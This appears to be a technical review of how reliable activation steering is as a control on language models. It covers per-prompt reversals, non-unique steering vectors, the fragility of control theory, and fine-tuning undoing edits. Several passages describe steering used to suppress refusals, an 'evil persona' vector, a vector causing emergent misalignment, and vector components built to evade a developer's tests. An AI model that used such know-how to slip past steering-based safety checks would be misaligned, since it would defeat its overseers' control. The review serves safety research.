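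Slopes varied widely within every set. Every set included questions with a negative slope, on which the vector pushed the model away from the intended behavior, and in several sets almost half the questions did. Averages had hidden this in earlier work.

Part of the variation had a trivial cause, which was how the answers were labeled. On some sets, steering worked better when the desired answer was labeled "A", and on others when it was "B" or "Yes". Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data, which should have prevented this bias. Much of the variation remained unexplained after they accounted for labels.

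*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested whether a better choice of training prompts would help and found that it didn't. With every type of prompt, steering raised the average score but moved 29 to 43 percent of the samples in the wrong direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports that vectors from seven types of prompt pointed in different directions but performed about equally well on 36 datasets.

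Braun also found that low agreement among the individual training differences, which a developer can compute in advance, predicted small effects and many reversals. For example, if two pairs of examples give the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average, but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it. The steering vector is the same in both cases, but in the second it describes neither example well. Measuring agreement can identify unreliable behaviors, but not which prompts will go wrong.

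These reversals come from multiple-choice tests of fairly old models, mainly Llama-2-7b-Chat, and a small negative slope may not change the model's answer. Later work suggests that the problem affects more than one method. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) varies the strength of steering and still finds that about a quarter of prompts resist it at standard strengths. Much stronger steering shifted nearly all of them but often made the text incoherent.

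### Predicting which prompts will respond

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that such failures are unavoidable for a fixed vector. A network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions must overlap. Different combinations of concepts can then add up to the same vector. In two dimensions, for example, the vector (1, 1) could be the sum of the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), or a third concept on its own. Whether steering brings out the target concept or suppresses it depends on the combination, which can't be determined from the vector alone.

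According to their theorem, nobody can reliably predict the outcome for one input from the steering vector and the direction in which that input's activations would need to move. They tested this on pairs of inputs for 100 concepts. If similar directions implied similar responses, the target concept should appear at similar steering strengths for both inputs in a pair. The correlation was −0.034, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Trends over many inputs were still predictable.

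But a developer can also start generating the text and watch what happens, which works considerably better. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, produced 1.4 million steered texts from three small models, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and a range of steering strengths. A language model judged whether each text answered the prompt coherently and showed the concept. The success rate rose with steering strength and then fell, because weak steering had too little effect and strong steering garbled the text. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and less between prompts. Averaged over all strengths, including useless ones, success rates were 11 to 23 percent.

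The researchers then let the steered model write up to six tokens, ran the unsteered model on the same tokens, and compared the activations. They trained a classifier on these comparisons to label each steering attempt as too weak, successful or too strong. For ordinary difference-of-means vectors, it reached a macro-F1 score of about 0.80 on concepts it had seen in training and 0.72 on new ones. Macro-F1 averages a measure of accuracy over the three classes, and a perfect score is 1. The first two tokens provided more than three quarters of the useful information. A search for the right strength, guided by the classifier, achieved about 98 percent of the best possible success rate while generating 11 percent as many tokens.

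This result supports the view that numerical models suffice, because the classifier uses only angles and lengths and doesn't interpret any direction. It is also consistent with the theorem of Gao and colleagues, since observing the steered model adds information that the two vectors don't contain. But the classifier mistook 20 to 37 percent of successful attempts for attempts that were too weak, and a safety controller that responds by steering harder could turn them into failures. The labels also don't distinguish a weak response from a reversed one, since the concept is missing from the text in both cases. Steering harder may help when the response is weak but will make a reversed response worse.

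### Broad traits and exact wording

Whether steering can reach a behavior also depends on how precisely the operator specifies it. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same aims at three levels of detail. For example, the broadest aim was for a model to express autonomy, the middle one was to do so by describing choices as its own, and the most detailed was to use the word "self-authored". A language model rated each answer from 0 to 4 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the researchers combined the ratings so that a low rating on any one lowered the total.

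| Gemma-2-9B | Broadest level | Finest level |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.76 | 0.07 |
| Steering vector trained on preferences | 2.94 | 1.72 |
| Prompting | about 3.0 | about 3.0 |

Fan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they applied difference-of-means steering to Gemma-2-2B. It succeeded in 27 percent of attempts for broad concepts such as a persona, but in only 12 percent for surface features such as emojis or capital letters. A developer may therefore be able to make a model more cautious in general but not make it include one specific warning. Many safety rules are specific in this way, such as a rule never to run a certain command.

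Better steering methods narrow the gap between steering and prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains interventions to imitate the effect of a prompt and sets the strength separately for each activation. Its best versions, which act on all layers, outperformed prompting on three models, although steering along a single direction could not imitate some types of instruction. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also counts side effects, and by that measure none of the activation methods it tested beat prompting on either of two models.

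A model may be able to produce a behavior when prompted and still not be steerable toward it. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, steered saved versions of a model from different points in its training. Steering toward anger had no notable effect until about 68 percent of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply, even though prompts could elicit anger earlier. Fear also became steerable at an early stage, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and remained hard to control. Developers therefore can't assume that a steering result from one version of a model holds for the next.

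### Testing one deployment

The feedback design that tolerates any g between 0.5 and 2 requires g to be in that range for every prompt, but in the multiple-choice tests, g had the wrong sign for a large share of prompts. A loop that regulates the average score can hide this. Suppose g is 1.5 for 70 percent of prompts and −0.5 for the rest. The average g is 0.9, which is within the range, and a loop that has to raise the average score by 0.6 settles at a strength of about 0.67. Scores then rise by 1.0 for the majority of prompts and fall by 0.33 for the rest. The operator sees that the controller has reached its target, even though the model is less cautious on 30 percent of prompts than it would have been without the controller.

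A developer can easily check for this by drawing prompts from real traffic, including long conversations, applying the vector at a few positive and negative strengths, and computing the slope for each prompt. If 29 percent of the slopes are negative, as in the best case of the 2025 tests, she has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one reversal in ten prompts. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in a thousand prompts fall outside her assumed range, she needs to test about 3,000 and find no reversals. Free text takes more work to test than multiple choice because she has to generate and score several answers at each strength. If she finds reversals, she can steer only the prompts whose response to the vector she can predict, or use prompting instead, and then test the new arrangement in the same way.

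Such a test can settle whether the operator controls the model's behavior on ordinary traffic. To cover attackers, it also has to include a deliberate search for prompts that reverse the response or produce the harmful output directly. Finding such a prompt proves that the model is unsafe in that respect, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it's safe, because nobody yet has an upper bound for a whole network.

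## Whether steering directions that test alike stay alike on new inputs

Suppose a developer has tested a steering vector on real traffic and found no reversals. Other vectors might have produced the same scores on the same prompts. If so, her results support those vectors as much as hers, including any that would misbehave on a prompt she didn't test.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it could produce the observations. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are not identifiable because infinitely many of them would produce the same observations. They say this holds even for a researcher who can read and change every activation at one layer.

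### Why behavior does not single out a vector

The proof takes a few lines. Let h be the activation at the steered layer, a list of d numbers, and let o be the logits for the next token. Adding αv to h changes the logits to approximately

o + αJv

where J is the Jacobian of o with respect to h. Now take any vector v₀ in the null space of J, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ has the same first-order effect as v. The same goes for v plus any multiple of v₀, which gives infinitely many vectors that point in different directions. The null space has d − rank(J) dimensions, so that is the number of independent ways in which an equivalent vector can differ from v.

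If the rank of J is d, the null space contains only the zero vector, and the proof doesn't show that any two different vectors are equivalent. This could happen, because J has a row for each token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in a typical model, and only d columns, about 4,000. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore rely on the effective rank, which is the number of singular values of J (the factors by which it stretches different directions) that exceed some small fraction of the largest. Directions with singular values below this cutoff still have a weak effect, so two vectors that differ along them are only approximately equivalent.

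Changing coordinates inside the network would also change v, but they accept that nobody can do this in a deployed model without altering its weights, so in practice only the null space matters.

They conclude that the limitation is "representational, not functional". A developer can steer with v, but her success gives her no reason to conclude that the model represents politeness with v, since v + v₀ would have worked equally well. The claim about representation holds wherever a null space exists, but the claim about function requires the two vectors to keep having similar effects on untested prompts.

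### A null space that changes with the prompt

Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent if they give the same outputs for every prompt at every strength. Vectors that met this definition would be interchangeable for control. But the proof uses the Jacobian at a single activation, and a nonlinear network has a different Jacobian for each prompt. Consider two activation components and one output:

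| Effect on the output | Tested prompts, J = (1, 0) | New prompt, J = (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| v = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| v′ = (1, 2) | 1 | 7 |

The difference between the vectors, (0, 2), is in the null space of J for the tested prompts but not for the new one. The developer could therefore tell the vectors apart with one test on the new prompt, but not with any number of further tests where J = (1, 0).

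Two vectors agree on a set of prompts only if their difference lies in every prompt's null space. If all prompts have the same null space, the difference never matters, at least to first order. If the null spaces have little in common, testing soon removes the ambiguity. With 4,096 activation components and Jacobians of rank 60 that each respond to different directions, 69 prompts would share no null direction. The danger arises between these cases, when the tested prompts share a null space that some other kind of prompt does not. For example, ordinary questions might share one null space while requests to run code have another.

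In the first version of their paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that more prompts don't help, but their example assumes that the network responds to the same 3,200 of 4,096 dimensions on every prompt. Skifstad and colleagues found low similarity between Jacobians in middle layers, where Venkatesh and Kurapath also steer, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

A real steering vector has behaved much like the example in the table. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* describes a vector optimized on a single input to make a model write harmful code. The vector also made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions in plain language. Testing it only on the original input would have revealed the harmful code but not these answers.

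Averaging Jacobians over prompts doesn't solve the problem. If the Jacobian is (1, 3) on one prompt and (1, −3) on another, the average is (1, 0), so adding (0, 2) appears to have no effect. In fact, it raises the output by 6 on the first prompt and lowers it by 6 on the second. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to find which words a direction disposes a model to say. The lens relies on an average of this kind, taken over prompts and token positions. That is reasonable for describing general tendencies, but a direction with almost no effect on average may have a strong effect on individual prompts.

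### The experiments on formality, politeness and humor

The paper has gone through at least four versions. In the earlier ones, Venkatesh and Kurapath wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts for each of three traits, such as a request for a professional email and one for a text to a friend. They used these to compute an ordinary difference-of-means vector v at a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and of Qwen2.5-3B. They then added to v a random vector at right angles to it, generated ten texts for each of 100 new prompts, and compared the scores with those of texts steered by v alone. They scored the texts using rules based on sentence length and on words typical of, for instance, formal or informal style.

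They measured the difference by Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. A d of 0.2 is conventionally a small effect, and they predicted that equivalent vectors would stay below it. They also steered with the random orthogonal vectors alone. With ten random vectors per trait, they found:

| | Cohen's d between v and v plus an orthogonal vector | Score of the orthogonal vector alone, as a share of v's |
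|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 0.08 | 100% |
| Qwen, politeness | 0.09 | 101% |
| Qwen, humor | 0.07 | 101% |
| Llama, formality | 0.10 | 97% |
| Llama, politeness | 0.09 | 100% |
| Llama, humor | 0.12 | 96% |

All the values of d are below 0.2, as predicted, but the scores of the orthogonal vectors alone make this result hard to interpret. Vectors in the null space should have had no effect by themselves, and vectors with a real effect on formality should have changed the score when added to v. The simplest explanation is that the scorer barely detected steering, so every vector got about the same score as no vector at all. If so, the small values of d don't show that adding an orthogonal vector to v leaves its effect unchanged.

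The results of a test at four steering strengths between 0 and 2 fit this explanation. The formality scores for v and the perturbed vector never differed by more than about 0.02, which the paper reports as less than 2.5 percent. These figures put the scores at around 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, so steering had little room to raise them. Venkatesh and Kurapath also attribute some of their odd values to ceiling effects.

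Cohen's d also compares only averages. If v scores 0.9 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the perturbed vector scores 0.5 and 0.9, then d is zero even though the scores differ on both prompts. Across prompts, the scores under the two vectors correlated at only 0.02 to 0.41. The ceiling may explain these low correlations too, but if it does, the data can't show that the vectors have similar effects on individual prompts.

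The perturbations may have been too small for the test to be informative. They have length 1 in one passage, but in another the perturbed vector is supposed to be about as long as v. Adding a vector at right angles to v makes it longer, so unless the researchers rescaled the sum, its length can stay about the same only if the perturbation is much shorter than v. If v has length 10 and the perturbation has length 1, the perturbed vector has length 10.05 and points within six degrees of v. Two vectors that close would have similar effects in almost any network, even one without a null space.

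#### Changes as long as the vector itself

An appendix avoids both problems by using orthogonal vectors as long as v and measuring logits directly. It reports the ratio

R = (distance between the logits under v and under v plus an orthogonal vector) / (distance between the logits under v and under a random vector alone)

R was below 1 in all six cases, which Venkatesh and Kurapath take as evidence of equivalence, but a network that responded equally to every direction, and so had no null space, would also give R below 1. This is because the random vector replaces v, while the orthogonal vector is added to it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles, so replacing v with a random vector of the same length moves the activation by about √2 times the length of v. Adding the orthogonal vector moves it by only the length of v. Such a network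 would therefore give R = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The six reported values average 0.70 and range from 0.49 to 0.90.

A large null space would have produced much lower values of R. If 94 percent of the dimensions had no effect on the network, the rest had equal effects, and v lay entirely within the rest, R would be about 0.24. Llama's three values average 0.59, which suggests that it responds somewhat more to v than to random directions. Qwen's values average 0.80.

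The most likely next token was the same under both vectors in 81 to 96 percent of cases. At 81 percent, if tokens are treated as independent, ten tokens in a row would all match only about 12 percent of the time. The model might choose the same token nearly as often with no steering, so that rate would be a useful baseline.

#### Shifted prompts and separately extracted vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the comparison on the original kind of prompt and on three others: new topics such as medicine and law, new genres such as tweets, and safety-related prompts such as ethical dilemmas. With two models and three traits, there were 24 combinations. The values of d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, all above the paper's limit of 0.2 for equivalence, and seven exceeded 0.5. The average was 0.34 on the original kind of prompt and 0.38 on the others. In the paper's latest version, d is about 0.7 even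 on the original kind.

Shifting the prompts made little difference, which the paper takes as evidence that non-uniqueness is robust. But the vectors had already failed the paper's test of equivalence before the shift, so the experiment can't show whether vectors that are equivalent on one kind of prompt remain so on another. The paper also doesn't explain why d on familiar prompts is three or four times as large in this experiment as in the main one.

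The latest version adds vectors from two extraction methods. This is a better comparison because neither vector is a copy of the other with something added, and it resembles what happens when two developers work separately. Braun's vectors, extracted from different types of prompt, are stronger evidence of this kind. They performed about equally well overall and tended to work badly on the same behaviors. But Braun compared averages over whole datasets, so the vectors may still fail on different prompts within a dataset.

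### How large the null space is

The latest version estimates the size of the null space from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, not from the Jacobian. This is the wrong measure, because covariance shows the directions in which activations vary between prompts, while the proof is about directions that don't affect the output of later layers. Suppose the output is h₁ + 5h₂, and h₂ is zero on all 200 prompts. The covariance method would classify h₂ as null, but adding 1 to h₂ changes the output by 5. This case matters in practice because steering often pushes activations outside their usual range.

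The number of prompts also limits the result. If each prompt contributes one activation, the covariance matrix from 200 prompts has rank at most 199. At least 95 percent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 90 percent of Qwen's 2,048 would then show no variance, even if the network used them.

The arithmetic is also wrong. Venkatesh and Kurapath report null spaces of 94 percent for Llama and 86 percent for Qwen, but their own ranks and dimensions give about 98.6 and 93.2 percent. Dividing the ranks by 1,000 instead of by the number of dimensions gives the reported figures. The first version assumed a rank of about 3,100 out of 4,096, which makes the null space about 24 percent.

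*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed 768 exact Jacobians for each of four models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 96 prompts per model, and fitted power laws to their singular values. A power law has no natural cutoff between directions that matter and directions that don't. For example, if the kth largest singular value were 1/k of the largest, 100 directions would pass a cutoff of 1 percent of the largest value, and 1,000 would pass a cutoff of 0.1 percent. The first version of Venkatesh and Kurapath's paper gives 0.01 percent as an example cutoff. All 4,096 directions would pass it, and the null space would be empty.

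*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for a large set of weak directions. It represents what Llama, Gemma and Qwen models do on a given input as a linear map, and finds that the map's effective dimension falls steadily from layer to layer. It measures this dimension by stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. A map with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a stable rank of only 2, although it responds to 101 directions. A low stable rank therefore means that a few directions dominate, but a long enough push along one of the others can still change the output.

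### What it would take to make the vector unique

The first version of the paper proposes four assumptions, any one of which is supposed to make steering vectors unique up to order and scale.

One possible assumption is that traits are statistically independent. If activations are a sum of traits, each multiplied by its own direction, then independent component analysis can recover the directions, provided that at most one trait has a normal distribution. It works because mixing independent traits makes them dependent. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent, z₁ + z₂ and z₂ are not. But real traits are rarely independent. Formal writing tends to be polite, and developers train a model to refuse precisely when a request is dangerous.

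Another assumption is that the true vector is sparse, meaning that it has few nonzero entries. Suppose the network's Jacobian J has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the observed effect is (1, 1). Both (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) produce this effect, and a developer who assumes sparsity would choose (0, 0, 1) because it has fewer nonzero entries. For this method to be reliable, J must nearly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that a network's Jacobian typically doesn't do this unless the prompts are chosen carefully. The true vector must also be sparse in the coordinates the developer uses. If the true vector in the example was (1, 1, 0), she would choose the wrong one.

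With data from several environments, a researcher can look for what stays the same. Formality may go with jargon in academic papers and with precise wording in contracts, so the part common to both should be formality itself. This requires sufficiently different environments, at least one more environment than there are traits, and no hidden common causes. Even then, according to the paper's appendix, the method recovers the traits only up to an invertible transformation, which leaves them mixed together.

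The last proposal is to require consistency across layers, on the theory that a null component at layer 8 usually becomes visible by layer 12. This contradicts the chain rule. The Jacobian J₈ from layer 8 to the output equals J₁₂M, where M is the Jacobian from layer 8 to layer 12. If J₈v₀ = 0, then J₁₂(Mv₀) = 0, so a component that is null at layer 8 is still null when it reaches layer 12. The paper's argument doesn't account for this because it replaces M with a single weight matrix.

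### A working version of the sparsity argument

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) prove uniqueness by assuming that two texts usually differ in only some concepts. This is a more plausible kind of sparsity than assuming that a steering vector has few nonzero entries. Their autoencoder learns to rebuild the difference between two texts' activations from as few directions as possible.

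Suppose language corresponds to (1, 0) and gender to (0, 1), and each pair of texts differs in only one of the two. Combining (1, 1) and (1, −1) could also reproduce every difference, but each difference would then take two directions instead of one. The sparsest solution, which uses the fewest directions per difference, is therefore the true one. Without the sparsity requirement, the method would find the space that the language and gender directions span, but not the directions themselves.

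The theorem assumes that activations are a linear function of concepts and that the directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, so there can't be more such concepts than activation dimensions. The concepts must also vary separately enough in the data, because no method could distinguish language from gender if the two always changed together. The theorem doesn't cover concepts that never vary in the data, which could include the trigger for a hidden behavior.

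Joshi and colleagues measured how well the learned directions matched known concepts on a scale where 1 is perfect. On word pairs with correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90 on Gemma-2-2B, against 0.58 for an existing autoencoder. On refusal, the behavior most relevant to safety, their method scored 0.62 and the autoencoder 0.61, while a probe trained on labels reached 0.90.

They also tested whether steering vectors transfer to new inputs. A vector for switching from English to French, learned from words for occupations, worked better on words for household objects than vectors from ordinary autoencoders did. This is the most direct evidence that a uniquely determined direction holds up better on new inputs, though they measured similarity between activations, not the text a model wrote. But when they gave the autoencoder more directions than there were concepts, the directions matched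 known concepts substantially less well, yet steering became more accurate. Steering can therefore improve even when the directions are less uniquely determined.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) builds on this work. It pairs activations from two contrasting datasets, trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences, and steers with each resulting direction to see what it does. A developer could use a method like this to split a steering vector into parts and test each one separately, which might reveal a component that has no effect on her usual prompts.

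### An experiment that would decide whether this matters

None of the experiments so far has compared two clearly different vectors that behave the same on one set of prompts and then tested them on another. A researcher could do so as follows:

1. Choose a behavior with real consequences, such as refusing dangerous requests, and a scorer that clearly distinguishes v from no steering and from a random vector of the same length.
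2. Compute exact Jacobians on a set of test prompts and find the directions that have almost no effect on any of them.
3. Among these directions, search for one that changes the model's behavior as much as possible on prompts of other kinds, such as long conversations, other languages and jailbreaks. Scale it to the length of v and add it to v to get v′.
4. Check that v and v′ give the same results, prompt by prompt, on fresh prompts of the tested kind.
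5. Compare them on further prompts of the other kinds that the search did not use.

If a thorough search finds no v′ that passes the tests in the fourth step and behaves differently in the fifth, non-uniqueness mostly matters to people who want to label directions. If the search does find one, passing those tests is not enough to show that a steering vector is safe. A developer who gets a vector from someone else then has to consider that it may contain a component chosen to evade her tests.

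A vector found by deliberate search may never arise by accident, so the researcher should also extract v several times from different prompts and repeat the last two steps with those vectors. If they have similar effects on the tested kind of prompt but not on the others, the problem affects every developer who uses steering, even when no one is trying to deceive her.

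## How much modeling error and steering strength a guarantee survives

Even after choosing a steering vector, a developer knows its effect only approximately. The feedback loop described earlier works for any g between 0.5 and 2, but only because she chose its gain for that whole range. A controller that is optimal for one exact value of g can fail when the true value differs by 1 percent.

### Doyle's counterexample

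Linear quadratic control, which Skifstad and colleagues adapted for steering, is guaranteed to tolerate some modeling error if the system it controls is linear and runs in continuous time, and the controller can measure the system's whole state. The loop then stays stable if the input has only half its assumed effect (a gain margin of 6 decibels) or lags by up to 60 degrees of phase, a sixth of a cycle.

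When the sensors show only part of the state, the controller also needs an observer. Engineers usually combine the regulator with the Kalman filter, which is the observer with the smallest average error for Gaussian noise. The combination, known as LQG control, is optimal if the equations are exact. Doyle showed in 1978 that it has no guaranteed margins at all. His plant is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

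dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v

where w and v are noise and m is the true strength of the input, which the controller takes to be 1. The designer picks a weight q on the squared deviation (x₁ + x₂)², and σ is the intensity of w when the sensor noise has intensity 1. The optimal regulator multiplies its estimate of x₁ + x₂ by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the observer multiplies its prediction error by d = 2 + √(4 + σ). With q = σ = 60, both f and d are 10.

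The loop can be stable only if both of these expressions are positive:

f + d − 4 + 2(m − 1)fd

1 + (1 − m)fd

With fd = 100, the first condition requires m to be above 0.92 and the second requires it to be below 1.01, so an input just over 1 percent stronger than assumed destabilizes the loop. The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since the loop is unstable at m = 0.925 even though both hold. A complete stability test narrows the range to about 0.93 to 1.01. If the controller could measure both components directly, the same f would stabilize the plant for every m above 0.2.

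An optimal controller need not be robust, because it minimizes an average cost for a plant with m exactly 1, with no penalty for failing at 1.01. A larger q makes the regulator hold the state more tightly, and a larger σ makes the observer rely more on its sensor. Both changes raise the gains, which moves the upper limit on m, 1 + 1/(fd), toward 1. Doyle remarked that engineers had often made these changes believing they improved a loop's sensitivity.

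Robust design gives up some performance to get a margin. With q = σ = 5, f and d are both 5, and the two conditions allow any m between 0.88 and 1.04, but the controller holds the state less tightly. A controller chosen to perform best in the worst case over a range of m will likewise do worse than Doyle's if m is exactly 1.

### Fragile systems take more data to learn

More data might seem to solve the problem, since an engineer who knows m to within 0.1 percent can live with a margin of 1 percent. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, calculate how much data that takes. They consider a linear system that the controller observes only in part, and any algorithm that turns N recorded runs into a stabilizing linear controller. The excess cost is how much worse this controller does than the best one. When one parameter is unknown and N is large enough,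 then for some system very close to the one under study the expected excess cost is at least

H / (4·I·N)

H measures how fast the cost rises when the designer's estimate of the parameter is slightly wrong, and I is the information about the parameter in a single run. The obvious method, estimating the parameter and then treating the estimate as exact, comes within a factor of two of this bound as N grows, so cleverer algorithms can't help much.

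In a discrete-time plant modeled on Doyle's, one number r sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on inputs, and H grows in proportion to r^(−3/2). Making r 100 times smaller multiplies the data needed by about 1,000, although the best achievable value of the control objective hardly changes. Learning to control this plant therefore gets much harder as sensors become more accurate and inputs are penalized less, even though both changes should make control easier. Lee and colleagues find the same rate for a plant that is stable without any control.

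Recordings of a loop that already works can also be uninformative. In one of their examples, runs under a nearly optimal controller contain no information about the unknown parameter, so the engineer has to add test inputs. The steering loop has the same problem once the score stays at its target and the strength stops changing. The log then repeats the same strength and score, which isn't enough to estimate the slope g.

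No amount of data corrects a wrong model structure. If the designer fixes one coefficient at 1 + ε when its true value is 1, the excess cost is proportional to ε²H no matter how many runs she records.

Lee and colleagues cite earlier results showing that some systems lack robustness under every controller. These include some that respond far more strongly in some directions than in others, and some that first respond in the wrong direction. In their own example of the second kind, the cost of learning can become arbitrarily large compared with the cost of control.

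### Layers are discrete steps

In discrete time, even a controller that measures the whole state has no uniform margin for error in the input's strength. Lee and colleagues show this with a fully observed version of their plant, where the loop becomes unstable if the input exceeds its assumed strength by a fraction of 2√r or more. With r = 0.0001, that is an excess of 2 percent.

Linear quadratic steering treats a network's layers as time steps, so the guaranteed margins of 6 decibels and 60 degrees don't apply to it, even though it reads the entire activation. A particular steering controller may still have a comfortable margin. In the earlier one-dimensional example, every layer amplifies deviations by 1.2 and the gain settles near 0.79. If the corrections have m times their assumed effect, each layer multiplies a deviation by 1.2 − 0.79m. Deviations shrink when this factor is between −1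 and 1, which holds for any m from about 0.25 to 2.8. But if a layer amplified deviations by 5 and the controller was designed to cancel them completely, the factor would be 5(1 − m), and deviations would shrink only if the error in the assumed effect were less than 20 percent.

A deviation can't grow forever within one pass because a network has a limited number of layers, but growth of 10% per layer still multiplies it by about 12 over 26 layers. The developer can look for such growth by repeating her tests with all the gains multiplied by 0.8 and then by 1.2, although the results hold only for the prompts she tests.

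### How the error grows with strength

An engineer usually worries that a motor or valve will do more or less than she commanded. A language model's developer adds exactly the vector she computed, so her uncertainty is about how the remaining layers respond. Part of it depends on how hard she steers. For small α, the change in the score is approximately

gα + cα²

and a linear controller ignores the second term. Suppose g = 1 and c = −0.1. The linear prediction is then 10 percent of the predicted change too high at α = 1 and 30 percent too high at α = 3. The slope, 1 − 0.2α, drops to 0.5 at α = 2.5, which is the lowest value the feedback loop was designed for. At α = 5 it reaches zero, and beyond that every correction makes the error worse. A bound on c would therefore give the developer a maximum strength for her guarantee.

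*Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) reports that moderate steering made several models less likely to show a response pattern called interpretive routing, without weakening their answers much. At higher strengths, the pattern partly returned in several models.

The size of c depends on the direction. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) estimated this curvature for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, four behaviors and three layers per model. For each behavior, they chose a token that signals it, such as the "I" that begins a refusal. They then took second derivatives of the token's negative log probability with respect to the steering vector, averaged over 12 prompts. The largest curvature ranged from 50 to 3,727 times the smallest.

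Ordinary steering vectors had only about 1 to 5 percent of their squared length in the 15 most curved directions. Subtracting that part shortened the vectors by less than 3 percent but cut the curvature along them by a median factor of four, and the trimmed vectors did better in all 25 tests on free text. The subtraction takes little extra work and doesn't require interpreting the directions.

Azizi and colleagues report that steering with the most curved part alone went wrong on 53 to 100 percent of prompts. But they count a prompt as going wrong if the steered model gives the unwanted token a higher probability than the wanted one, which may have been true without steering. Their curvature estimates also can't serve as an uncertainty bound, because an average over 12 prompts doesn't limit the curvature on the next prompt. The researchers note that their bounds hold at a strength of 1 but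 not above it.

A linear model can work quite well for averages. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) first found the widest range of strengths at which each vector left the text intact. They then steered at five strengths within that range on 96 prompts, and another language model scored the answers. The average scores departed only slightly from a straight line. But averages don't show the reversals described earlier, in which g changes sign between prompts at a fixed strength.

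### Fine-tuning after the vector was made

Developers and their customers often train a model further after its release. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), Glass, Tucker and colleagues built steering into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. To suppress refusal, they altered the matrices that write to the activations, reducing or eliminating their output along the refusal direction. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data.

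| Average over five models | Original | Steered | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers (tokens) | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

Only about 0.1 percent of the supervised examples contained refusals, but they undid 69 percent of the effect. Results for brevity varied widely around the average, with three models keeping the full effect, one losing most of it, and another losing all of it. The two kinds of training used different data, so the table doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally preserves these effects better than supervised training.

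Fine-tuning had restored on average only 0.4 percent of what the edit had removed from the weights along the refusal direction, so the models had started refusing again by some other route. A developer who checked only that her edit was intact would have concluded that it still worked. Here the return of refusals made the models safer, but nothing suggests that the effect of an edit meant to make models safer would survive fine-tuning any better.

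*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) offers some evidence about vectors that a developer adds while the model runs, which Glass and colleagues didn't test. It moved vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning between the base version of a model and versions fine-tuned from it. In several of these transfers, the vectors gave between 28 and 74 percent of the improvement that the receiving model's own vectors gave. The direction remained useful, but a range for g measured on one version would have been badly wrong for the other.

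### Activations that no prompt produces

Steering also puts the model into states that nobody has observed during normal use. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation is almost surely one that no prompt could produce.

Intuitively, there are far more possible vectors than prompts, as with the outputs discussed earlier. The activations that prompts produce at a given layer and position take up no volume in a continuous space, so a randomly shifted activation has zero probability of exactly matching one of them.

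A developer computes a steering vector from the model itself, so the vector isn't random. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat the model's weights as random, as they are before training. For any two prompts, the squared distance between one prompt's steered activation and the other's natural activation is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero for all weights or nonzero with probability one. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero, and they rely on earlier work to extend the result to trained models. Someone could choose a vector that makes the two activations match at one token, but they would almost surely differ at the next.

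The experiments used three models with 0.5 to about 1 billion parameters and steering vectors that suppress refusal or add an evil persona. An algorithm that recovers prompts from natural activations worked every time without steering and failed at the first token with it. Choosing the closest token at each position instead mostly recovered the original prompt, which the model then answered in its usual way. Another experiment put up to 64 examples of compliance in the prompt. With 32 or more examples, the model often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones, so prompting and steering produced similar behavior through different activations.

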